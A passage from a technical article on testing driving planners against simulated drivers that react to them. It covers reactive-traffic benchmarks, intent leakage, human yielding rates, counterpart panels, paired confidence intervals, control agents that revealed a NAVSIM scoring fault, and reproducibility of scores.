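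In one scene, the ego vehicle merges from a ramp onto a main road earlier than the human driver did in the recording. CTG's car on the main road keeps almost exactly to its recorded movement and hits the ego vehicle. CATK's car brakes, but not hard enough. Only TrajTok's car slows down in time.

The benchmark's developers conclude that better realism doesn't necessarily bring better responses. Their best evidence is MTR, which strayed furthest from the recordings but had only a quarter as many collisions as CTG. They also note that CATK is slightly more realistic than SMART but responds slightly worse, though the difference in responses amounts to about two collisions in the whole benchmark and could easily be chance. Realism is still some guide, since the three models closest to the recordings also had the fewest collisions. MTR's low count may also overstate how well it responds. Its cars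 steered more sharply than a real car could in 14.3% of time steps, against 2.5% under replay, so they may have avoided some collisions by impossible swerves.

Developers who tune a model for realism can also make it slower to respond. A traffic model can plan several steps at once and carry them out before observing the scene again. In earlier work on the Waymo contest, models scored better when they replanned less than once every two seconds, because each new plan added a little error. In *ReactSim-Bench*, replanning more than once a second generally reduced collisions, because the model could respond sooner to what the ego was doing.

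The first of the benchmark's two important gaps is that the ego can't respond to the simulated drivers. This is log replay with the roles reversed. If a simulated driver hesitates, the ego won't react by going first or waving the driver on, so the test can't show how a negotiation would develop.

Second, no measure in *ReactSim-Bench* penalizes needless yielding. Montali and colleagues had already warned that a model can reduce its collision rate to zero by keeping its vehicles still. Under the benchmark's fault rule, a stationary vehicle is never to blame, so a simulator in which every driver braked gently to a halt and stayed there would score very well once the cars had stopped.

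### Responding before there is anything to see

A simulated driver may also respond too early. Suppose a tester instructs car A to cut in late in front of car B. Car B should keep its speed until A begins to move over. But many traffic models plan all the vehicles together, so information about A's instruction can reach the part of the model that drives B. Car B then slows down before A moves and opens a gap, which turns the dangerous cut-in into an easy lane change.

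Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026), in *CaFe*, call this *intent leakage*. Let $C_i$ be the private instruction to vehicle $i$, $h_t$ the movements that everyone has seen so far, and $\xi$ the simulator's random numbers. A simulator has no leakage if each vehicle's next movement $b^i_t$ satisfies

$$p(b^i_t\mid h_t,\xi,C_1,\dots,C_N)=p(b^i_t\mid h_t,\xi,C_i)$$

An instruction to another vehicle can affect vehicle $i$ only through movements that have already happened. If A drifts towards the lane marking, B may still anticipate a lane change and brake.

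An early response is hard to identify in a single run, because people sometimes slow down early for their own reasons. Tung and colleagues therefore run each scene twice with the same random numbers. In the first run, some vehicles have instructions. In the second, none do, but the vehicles that had instructions repeat their movements from the first run exactly. The other vehicles see the same movements both times, so if they behave differently, the instructions must have leaked.

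The test covered 1,000 scenes, about 750 of which had suitable vehicles nearby. The measure was the number of moving vehicles within 30 metres that ended up more than half a metre from their position in the other run.

| What the model uses to drive each car | Nearby cars affected after 8 seconds | Waymo realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody's instructions | 82.7% | 0.765 |
| Its own instruction and other cars' planned paths | 26.7% | 0.763 |
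| ECoSim, an existing model | 22.6% | 0.769 |
| Its own instruction and past movements only | 0.0% | 0.748 |
| CaFe | 0.0% | 0.763 |

The realism score does not detect leakage. ECoSim had the highest score in the table, yet leakage affected more than a fifth of nearby cars. A small early difference affects other cars and grows, so the 82.7% doesn't mean that four out of five drivers braked early. After one second, the figure was only 22.2%. In a separate check, the researchers let all the vehicles move freely and gave only A an instruction. In the model that had access to other cars' planned paths, B changed course or speed before A did in just 2.6% of runs.

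The simplest fix is to let each car use only past movements, but this makes drivers worse at anticipating. When A repeated its earlier movements, B hit it in 9.8% of runs with this method, compared with 5.8% with CaFe. CaFe makes two plans for every vehicle. The private plan follows the vehicle's own instruction and determines how it moves. The public plan leaves out all instructions and predicts what the vehicle will do, as an observer would, from the movements so far. Each car can use the others' public plans but not their private ones.

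Tung and colleagues tested only instructions in words, but a planned path for the ego could leak in the same way. The model in *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which generates video of a driving scene, receives the ego's whole path for the next 4.8 seconds before it predicts how other vehicles will move. A neighbouring vehicle could therefore make room for a lane change that won't start for another three seconds. To check for this, an evaluator could give the model two ego paths that are identical for the first two seconds and then diverge. If the other vehicles move differently during those two seconds, they are responding to something they couldn't have seen.

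A simulated driver that makes room too early can hide a planner's reliance on other drivers yielding. A planner that cuts in without signalling needs the driver behind to notice and brake in time. If that driver has already made room, the test can't show whether they would have done so.

### Judging a response that nobody recorded

Avoiding collisions and leakage is only a minimum requirement. It is harder to check whether the counterpart responds as a person would, because when the ego does something new, no recording directly shows how a person would have responded. Researchers have tried at least three substitutes for such a recording.

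The first check is to count how often simulated drivers yield. *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents another video model, which takes the first image, the ego vehicle's path and a short text description as input. The paper measures how often neighbouring vehicles slow down when the ego vehicle forces its way in.

| Traffic | Yielded | "False collisions" |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.0% | 100.0% |
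| Vista, an earlier video model | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| CausalDrive, told to be "Polite" | 82.0% | 18.0% |

The results show that CausalDrive's traffic can respond and that the text influences how, but not that 82% is a realistic rate of yielding. Yan and colleagues asked for polite drivers, and they don't report how often people yield in the same situations. The two columns also add up to 100% in every row, so each refusal to yield apparently counts as a false collision. Some real drivers do refuse, and a planner that forces its way in should be tested against them.

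Their collection of recorded cut-ins can't easily supply the missing human rate either. It includes a cut-in only if the car behind brakes harder than 1.5 m/s² or the time to collision suddenly drops, so it leaves out drivers who had calmly made room beforehand.

The second substitute is to ask people which response looks better. Wang and colleagues showed 34 raters pairs of videos with the same starting scene and the same ego manoeuvre. One video in each pair came from ReactDrive and the other from one of five rival models, and the raters didn't know which was which. In 623 comparisons across 50 scenes, they judged that ReactDrive's traffic responded more appropriately 96.0% of the time.

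ReactDrive clearly won, but only against those rivals. If four models never yield and the fifth yields too readily, the fifth may still win every comparison. Raters may also have penalized traffic that looked distorted, since they preferred ReactDrive's picture quality in 91.8% of cases. The camera faces forward, so raters couldn't see the driver behind, who is often the person who most needs to respond when the ego vehicle brakes or changes lanes. A stricter study would show the scene from above and mix in real recordings to test whether raters could tell them from the simulated videos.

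Chang and colleagues used the third substitute, the effect on planners' scores. They trained their SPACeR drivers by having them practise with one another and rewarding actions to which a model of human driving assigns a high probability. They then scored about 40 planners in replayed traffic, in CAT-K traffic (called CATK in *ReactSim-Bench*) and in SPACeR traffic. The SPACeR scores correlated less with the replay scores than the CAT-K scores did. They take this as evidence that their drivers respond more.

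Simulated drivers who respond would lower the correlation with replay, but so would drivers who behave erratically, because random braking also changes which planners do well. A low correlation shows that the choice of traffic matters, as did the conflicting planner rankings in the SMART study and *nuPlan-R*, but it doesn't show which traffic is better. To find that out, the evaluator needs the planners' results among human drivers, much as the studies of simulated customers compared an agent's success rate with simulated customers to its success rate with human customers.

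### Matching the human rate in each situation

If developers compete for the highest rate of yielding, they will produce the over-polite counterpart that made IDM traffic misleading. The target should be the rate at which people yield, and the counterpart has to match it in each kind of situation, because its average rate can be right even when its rate in every situation is wrong.

In the earlier merge example, going first scores 1, waiting scores 0.6 and a crash loses 10. Suppose wide and narrow gaps are equally common, and people yield in 98% of merges with a wide gap and 62% of those with a narrow one. A simulated driver who yields 80% of the time regardless of the gap matches the human average.

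| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| People who yield | 98% | 62% |
| Value of always going, among people | 0.78 | −3.18 |
| Simulated drivers who yield | 80% | 80% |
| Value of always going, in simulation | −1.20 | −1.20 |

With human drivers, going at a wide gap is better than waiting, but the simulation scores it as a serious mistake. Going at a narrow gap is far more dangerous with human drivers than in the simulation. A planner that judges gaps well scores no higher, because the simulated drivers treat all gaps alike.

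The simulated driver's timing has to be realistic too. If the driver yields as often as people do but always brakes at the first sign of movement, the test would still miss a planner that is slow to notice refusals. The evaluator should therefore compare when simulated and human drivers start to brake and how hard, as well as whether they yield.

Coupled driving studies can supply some of these human figures. A developer could pair simulated drivers with people, use the starting positions from the merging experiment by Siebinga and colleagues, and check whether the simulated drivers go first as often as the human drivers did from each position.

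Measuring precisely how often people yield takes many encounters. If 90 out of 100 people yield, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. That is just enough to conclude that always going is a mistake in the merge example, where it is the better policy only if more than 96.4% of people yield. With 30 people, the margin would be about 11 points, and a simulated driver who yields 98% of the time would look consistent with the human data while making always going wrongly appear to be the better policy.

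## How to build a test suite that takes responses into account

A single simulated driver is unlikely to reproduce all the ways people react, and the choice of counterpart changes the score, as *TurnFlow* found for chat assistants. It is safer to run each agent against several counterparts with known habits and report each result separately.

Suppose a developer has two versions of a driving planner, Bold and Patient, and can release only one. Each has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that has priority. The developer could proceed as follows.

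1. State which responses matter for the intended use. For this turn, they are whether the oncoming driver slows down, how soon and how hard. For a refund chatbot, they might be whether customers answer the question it asked and correct its mistakes.
2. Select situations where the agent's action should change the counterpart's. As in *ReactSim-Bench*, the conflict should need a response and be avoidable. A quick check is to run each scene twice with a responsive driver, once with the planner going and once with it waiting. If the other driver does the same thing both times, the scene can't test interaction.
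3. Assemble a panel of counterparts, such as the six in the table below.
4. Run every agent from the same starting states against the whole panel, and fix the list of starting states before seeing any results.
5. Report the score with each counterpart, the spread and the worst plausible case, beside a mean weighted by how common each kind of behaviour is among people.
6. Repeat a sample of the runs with people.

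| Counterpart | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Unintended changes between software versions | Produces false failures, and yields to agents that did nothing to earn it |
| Yields early | Needless waiting | Hides assumed deference |
| Yields late | Slow or panicky reactions to an unclear situation | Its timing may suit one agent by luck |
| Holds course | Assumed deference | Makes excessive caution look wise |
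| Learned model | Trouble with ordinary, mixed behaviour | May react badly to moves missing from its training data |
| Trained against the agent | Weaknesses nobody thought of | May do things no person would |

The three drivers in the middle of the panel come from the hold-course test for assumed deference. They are easy to program, and their behavior is easy to describe, which helps explain scores.

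### Two planners and four counterparts

The developer runs both planners from 200 starting states with four of these counterparts. Each run scores between 0 and 100, and a crash the planner could have prevented scores 0. The averages below are invented.

| Counterpart | Bold (invented) | Patient (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 88 | 82 |
| Yields early | 94 | 85 |
| Yields late | 86 | 83 |
| Holds course | 38 | 78 |

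Bold leads Patient by six points on replay. In most of the recordings the oncoming driver had slowed to let the human turn, so the replayed car slows for Bold too. Bold also wins when the driver brakes late, but loses by 40 points when the driver doesn't brake at all. Bold's scores range over 56 points and Patient's over only seven.

The developer can combine the results in a weighted mean, $\sum_k w_k s_k$, where $w_k$ is the estimated share of real drivers who behave like counterpart $k$ and $s_k$ is the planner's score with that counterpart. Replay gets no weight because it isn't a kind of driver.

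| Yield early / yield late / hold course | Bold | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 86.8 | 83.9 |
| 64% / 20% / 16% | 83.4 | 83.5 |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 81.2 | 83.2 |

If 20% of drivers yield late, Bold's lead is $7.8-49h$ points, where $h$ is the share who hold their course. The lead disappears when $h$ is about 16%. If the developer observes 100 people in similar conflicts and 12 hold their course, the margin of error puts $h$ between about 6% and 18%, so the developer can't tell which planner has the higher mean. If 48 out of 400 held their course, the range would be about 9% to 15%, and Bold would have the higher mean.

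That still wouldn't make Bold the right choice. Its score of 38 against drivers who hold their course could come from crashing in 58% of those runs and scoring 90 in the rest. If 10% of drivers hold their course, Bold would crash in about one conflict in 17 and still have the better weighted mean. This can happen because a crash lowers a run's score by at most 100 points. A developer should therefore set a separate limit on crashes that applies no matter how much progress the agent makes.

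The worst plausible case here is the driver who holds course. The developer should write down why anything worse, such as a driver who rams the planner on purpose, counts as implausible.

### A paired confidence interval

At the weights in the last row, Patient leads by 2.0 points. Some left turns are harder than others, and this variation can drown out such a small difference. Because both planners started from the same 200 states, the developer can remove much of it by subtracting Bold's weighted score from Patient's in each state before averaging. With $\bar d$ as the mean of these differences and $s_d$ as their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

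$$\bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}=2.0\pm1.96\times\frac{12}{\sqrt{200}}=2.0\pm1.7$$

The figure of 12 is also invented. The developer would get it if each planner's weighted scores had a standard deviation of 17 and the two planners' scores had a correlation of 0.75. If the developer had tested each planner on a different set of 200 states, the margin would be 3.3 points, and the interval would include zero.

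The formula assumes that the 200 differences are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the starting states come from 40 recordings, five from each, and differences from the same recording have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the mean is then $1+4\times0.3=2.2$ times as large, and the margin grows to 2.5 points, so Patient's lead is no longer clear. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that draws whole recordings at random, with all their starting states, and recalculates the lead thousands of times.

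If the counterpart's behaviour is partly random, repeating runs from the same starting state helps, but usually less than adding new starting states. Suppose the differences have a variance of 144, of which 100 comes from the starting states and 44 from chance within each state. Running each starting state five times would cut the margin from 1.7 to 1.4 points. Using 1,000 independent starting states once each would take the same number of runs and cut it to 0.7.

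All these intervals are calculated as if the weights were exact. The developer should also recalculate the lead at both ends of the plausible range for $h$, because the uncertainty about people may well be larger than the uncertainty about the planners.

### Control agents that ignore everyone else

A *control agent* is a deliberately limited agent that shows how much of a score requires the skill under test. For interaction, the obvious control follows the road and ignores other traffic. Suppose it scores 92 among drivers who yield early and 12 among those who hold course. The first score is higher than Patient's, so runs with early-yielding drivers can show whether a planner wastes time but don't measure interaction.

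A control that always waits is also useful, because Patient's scores are so even that it may just be letting everyone pass. If the control scored 76 with every driver, Patient's 78 against the course-holding driver would be only slightly better than always waiting. Its 85 among early yielders would be stronger evidence that it can take a gap when another driver offers one.

*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used controls of the first kind to check NAVSIM v2.2, a version of the driving benchmark described earlier. One control, Ignore-All, drives straight ahead as if the road were empty. The other follows the planned route on a map but receives no information about other road users. The scorer still took the traffic into account.

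| Agent | Score with the affected software | Score with the faulty step bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Follows the route, blind to traffic | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Human replay | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 86.2 |

Both blind agents scored higher than a replay of the human driver over the test set of 12,146 scenes. This result applies to one software setup, in which Wei and colleagues computed the single-stage score on the original scenes with public code version 0a380a9, on an x86-64 processor with Python 3.9.23, NumPy 1.23.4, SciPy 1.13.1, OpenCV 4.9.0 and OpenBLAS.

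The error began with a sensible rule. NAVSIM v2 drops certain penalties if the human in the recording committed the same fault, so a planner isn't penalized for crossing a lane marking where the human also had to. To check for such faults, the scorer runs both the planner's path and the human's through the same simulated vehicle. One step estimates the vehicle's speed from points along the path, and with the affected software it could produce absurd speeds. In a diagnostic set of 32 scenes, the median planned path ended about 20 metres away, but the median simulated car ended five kilometres away.

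The simulated human also left the road in nearly every scene. The scorer therefore dropped the penalties for leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and straying from the lane, whatever the planner had done. The remaining penalties included those for collisions and near misses, which a car that has left the map seldom incurs. That probably explains why the blind agents came first. Ignore-All failed the collision check in 4.9% of scenes, compared with 10.7% for the human replay.

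The route-following control beat the human by 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of 4.4 to 6.2 from a bootstrap over whole recordings. A carefully computed interval therefore doesn't make a score meaningful. Ignore-All had a similar lead when the traffic replayed its recording, so yielding traffic didn't cause the result.

When Wei and colleagues ran the same scorer code with newer library versions on 450 scenes, the human scored 98.8 and Ignore-All 12.5. Replacing only the faulty calculation also put the human ahead, but by 62.8 to 43.9, so the size of the gap depends on the repair. They don't know how many published results the fault affects, because papers rarely list the software versions needed to check. They also didn't test whether the fault changes the ranking on the benchmark's final two-stage score. They recommend that evaluators publish the relevant software versions, the scores of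 blind controls and the share of penalties that the scorer dropped.

Even with the fault removed, Ignore-All's low score is weak evidence about interaction, because the other control scored 32 points more just by following the route. Blindness to traffic may not explain all of the remaining gap between Ignore-All and the human either, since Ignore-All is a very simple driver in other ways. A better control would drive as well as possible with the traffic hidden.

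*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) modifies DrivoR, a leading camera-based planner, by replacing its view of the current scene with compressed camera data from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These memories can show the road layout and how busy the place tends to be, but not where other vehicles are now. The planner still received its own speed and, on NAVSIM, its acceleration.

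| Benchmark | With cameras | With memories only | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2, difficult scenes | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, recorded traffic | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

On NAVSIM v1, letting the planner see current traffic added only 2.6 points. The main reasons seem to be that the test is short and that the vehicle's starting speed and acceleration already provide information. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the planner could detect the braking, combine it with its memory of a junction ahead, and keep slowing down. It also drove more cautiously than the camera version in places where traffic was usually heavy.

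A longer test isn't enough to fix this. HUGSIM episodes lasted up to 56 seconds, but they came from 12 mostly straight routes, and the planner with memories did almost as well as the one with cameras. The gap was much wider on Bench2Drive, which has long routes designed around encounters with other vehicles. Löwens and colleagues recommend adding road users who weren't in the recording, as RealEngine does. The RealEngine figures are rough, since the version with added road users has only 21 tests, and the planner with neither cameras nor memories did better there than the one with memories. Even so, a developer planning to spend months on better handling of other drivers should first check whether that improvement would change the benchmark score.

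### Faults, unavoidable crashes and costs to others

To decide who caused a crash, the developer can check whether the oncoming driver could still have stopped when Bold entered their path. At 10 m/s, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20 metres. If only 12 metres remained, even an attentive driver would have hit Bold, so the crash is Bold's fault regardless of where the cars touched. If 35 metres remained, an attentive driver would have stopped, so the crash shows how Bold copes with an inattentive one. It helps to count the two kinds of crash separately, because only the second kind becomes rarer when people pay more attention.

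Benchmarks also penalize collisions differently. *MORE* (2026) notes that NAVSIM gives a lighter penalty for hitting a static object. A test suite should therefore report raw collision counts alongside any score that includes such weightings.

Some conflicts can't be avoided, and the waiting control can help find them. If it crashes too, the developer should inspect the scene and probably report it separately. Including such scenes in the overall score also makes the difference between planners look smaller. If 15% of the course-holding runs were unavoidable and both planners scored zero in them, a gap of 47 points in the rest would appear as the 40 in the table. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), guidance from the French transport ministry, recommends including foreseeable unsafe behaviour, such as a wrong-way driver or a sudden crossing, but doesn't expect an automated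 vehicle to avoid every resulting collision.

A good score can also come at someone else's expense. Bold's 94 among early yielders doesn't show how hard those drivers had to brake, so the developer should record their braking and delay as well. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which tests coding agents with simulated users based on recorded sessions, puts such a cost into the score. It multiplies the agent's success score by

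$$\frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1}$$

where $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after their opening request. If the real user sent three and the simulated user needs seven, a success score of 0.8 becomes 0.4. This catches an agent that succeeds only because a patient user keeps correcting it. It is harsh on useful questions, though. One extra message in that session would cost the agent 20% of its score, even if the answer prevented a serious mistake. Reporting success and messages separately lets readers judge the trade for themselves.

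### Checking a sample with people

The developer should choose starting states where the planners' ranking depends on the counterpart, because people's behaviour matters most there. Drivers in a coupled simulator then face both planners from the same positions, without knowing which is which. Based on the panel at the 60/20/20 weights, Bold should score about 81 in this test.

Suppose Bold scores 70 with people. If 20% of drivers yield late, the panel can match that score only if 40% hold their course. If the developer saw only 20% of people hold their course, the simulated drivers must differ from people in some other way, perhaps by braking sooner or harder. The developer should correct the simulated drivers before using the panel to choose between planners.

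Chatbot evaluators can compare simulated customers with real ones in two ways. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) first gives the simulated customer the start of a real conversation and compares its next message with what the real customer wrote. It then runs whole conversations, which reveal problems that don't show up in single messages. But whole conversations don't show whether the simulated customer or the assistant caused a problem, because an unrealistic assistant may have drawn unusual replies from a realistic customer.

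Regulators have started to ask for similar evidence in driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal for UN guidance under which tests should capture a sufficiently broad range of other road users' behaviour. The proposal also encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated their number of participants. A June 2026 amendment to the proposed UN technical regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and identify its limitations.

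A developer could apply that amendment to each counterpart with a short list of the actions it responds to and those it ignores.

According to Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, UN Regulation 185 takes effect in January 2027 and will require assessors to judge whether a manufacturer's tests are suitable in "coverage, consistency, and relevance". Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial interest in the requirement. A panel with no counterpart that holds its course would be hard to defend on coverage, however many scenes it had.

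Other standards leave the behaviour of counterparts largely to the evaluator. ISO/PAS 34506 (ISO, 2026), a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments published in October 2026, does not cover the validation of individual simulation models, which presumably include models of other drivers. Euro NCAP's *supporting protocol safe driving crash avoidance virtual testing* requires virtual targets to have the same dimensions as the physical ones, but this does not ensure that they brake at the right time.

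### Tuning to the panel, and what it costs

Once a panel is public, developers will adjust their agents to it. *Driving on Registers* (2026), the paper that introduced DrivoR, lists separate weights for the two versions of NAVSIM, which the agent uses to choose among candidate paths. For the first version, the weights for time to collision, progress and comfort are 5, 5 and 2, the same as in the benchmark's formula. Such tuning is open and legitimate, but a gain from it may not carry over to a different way of scoring.

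The same can happen with counterparts. If the late yielder always brakes after exactly 1.5 seconds, a planner can learn to push forward for 1.4 seconds. The evaluator can publish the types of counterpart and a practice set, but draw new braking times and strengths for the final test. The starting states in that test should also come from separate recordings. *S2Planner* points out that NAVSIM v1 has no standard set of scenes for choosing between versions of a planner. It advises developers to build one from driving logs they don't use for training and to publish its scene identifiers.

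An opponent trained against the agent is harder to prepare for if the evaluator trains a new one for each agent, but it also takes more computing time than any other member of the panel. A fixed panel takes much less. Two planners, six counterparts and 200 starting states make 2,400 runs, which at 15 seconds each add up to ten hours of simulated driving. Twenty computers simulating in real time would finish in half an hour.

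A sensible schedule is to run replay after every software change, the fixed counterparts every night, and the trained opponent and human sample before a release. If Bold has already crashed into most of the drivers who hold course, there is no need to train an adversary to show that Bold can be beaten.

### Do responsive tests lose comparability?

Responsive traffic behaves differently around different planners, so Bold and Patient no longer face identical events. Their results are still comparable, just as two chess players' results against the same opponent are comparable even though they see different moves. The developer has to keep the starting position, the counterpart's policy and, as far as possible, its random draws the same.

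Running both planners with the same random seeds keeps luck from differing between them. A seed is a number from which a simulator generates its random choices, so the same seed gives a driver the same reaction time and the same willingness to yield in Bold's run and in Patient's. The programmer has to assign the random numbers by driver and time step. If all the drivers draw from a single sequence, one extra draw in Bold's run shifts every later number, and the two planners face different luck.

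To keep each counterpart's policy fixed, the developer stores its exact code and settings, along with the software versions of the simulator and scorer. When a better driver model becomes available, the developer runs the same planners against both the old and new models for a while, so that nobody mistakes a score change caused by the new model for progress in the planners.

Tests with fixed traffic need this discipline too. *EponaX* (2026) gives the human reference a score of 97.9 on the main NAVSIM v2 test set, while *SimWAM* (2026) gives it 90.3, so a planner that scores 92 would beat the human reference in *SimWAM* but not in *EponaX*. The component scores they list are the same except for progress, which is 97.8 in *EponaX* and 87.4 in *SimWAM*. Different versions of the evaluator may partly explain the gap, since *WA-JEPA* (2026) distinguishes scores from before and after a correction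 to the official code.

Averages can mislead even when the versions match. *S2Planner* warns against applying NAVSIM's formula to columns of averages. Suppose a planner crashes in half the scenes and leaves the road in the other half. Each check has a 50% pass rate, so multiplying the rates would give a score of up to 25, even though the planner scored zero in every scene. The evaluator should calculate each scene's score before averaging, and publish the scene scores so that others can compute paired intervals.

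Replay is still useful in the suite as a regression test, which checks whether a software change altered anything it shouldn't have. If a new version of Patient takes the same actions as the old one, it must get the same result in every replayed scene. If a result changes, the developer knows which scenes to rerun with drivers who can respond.
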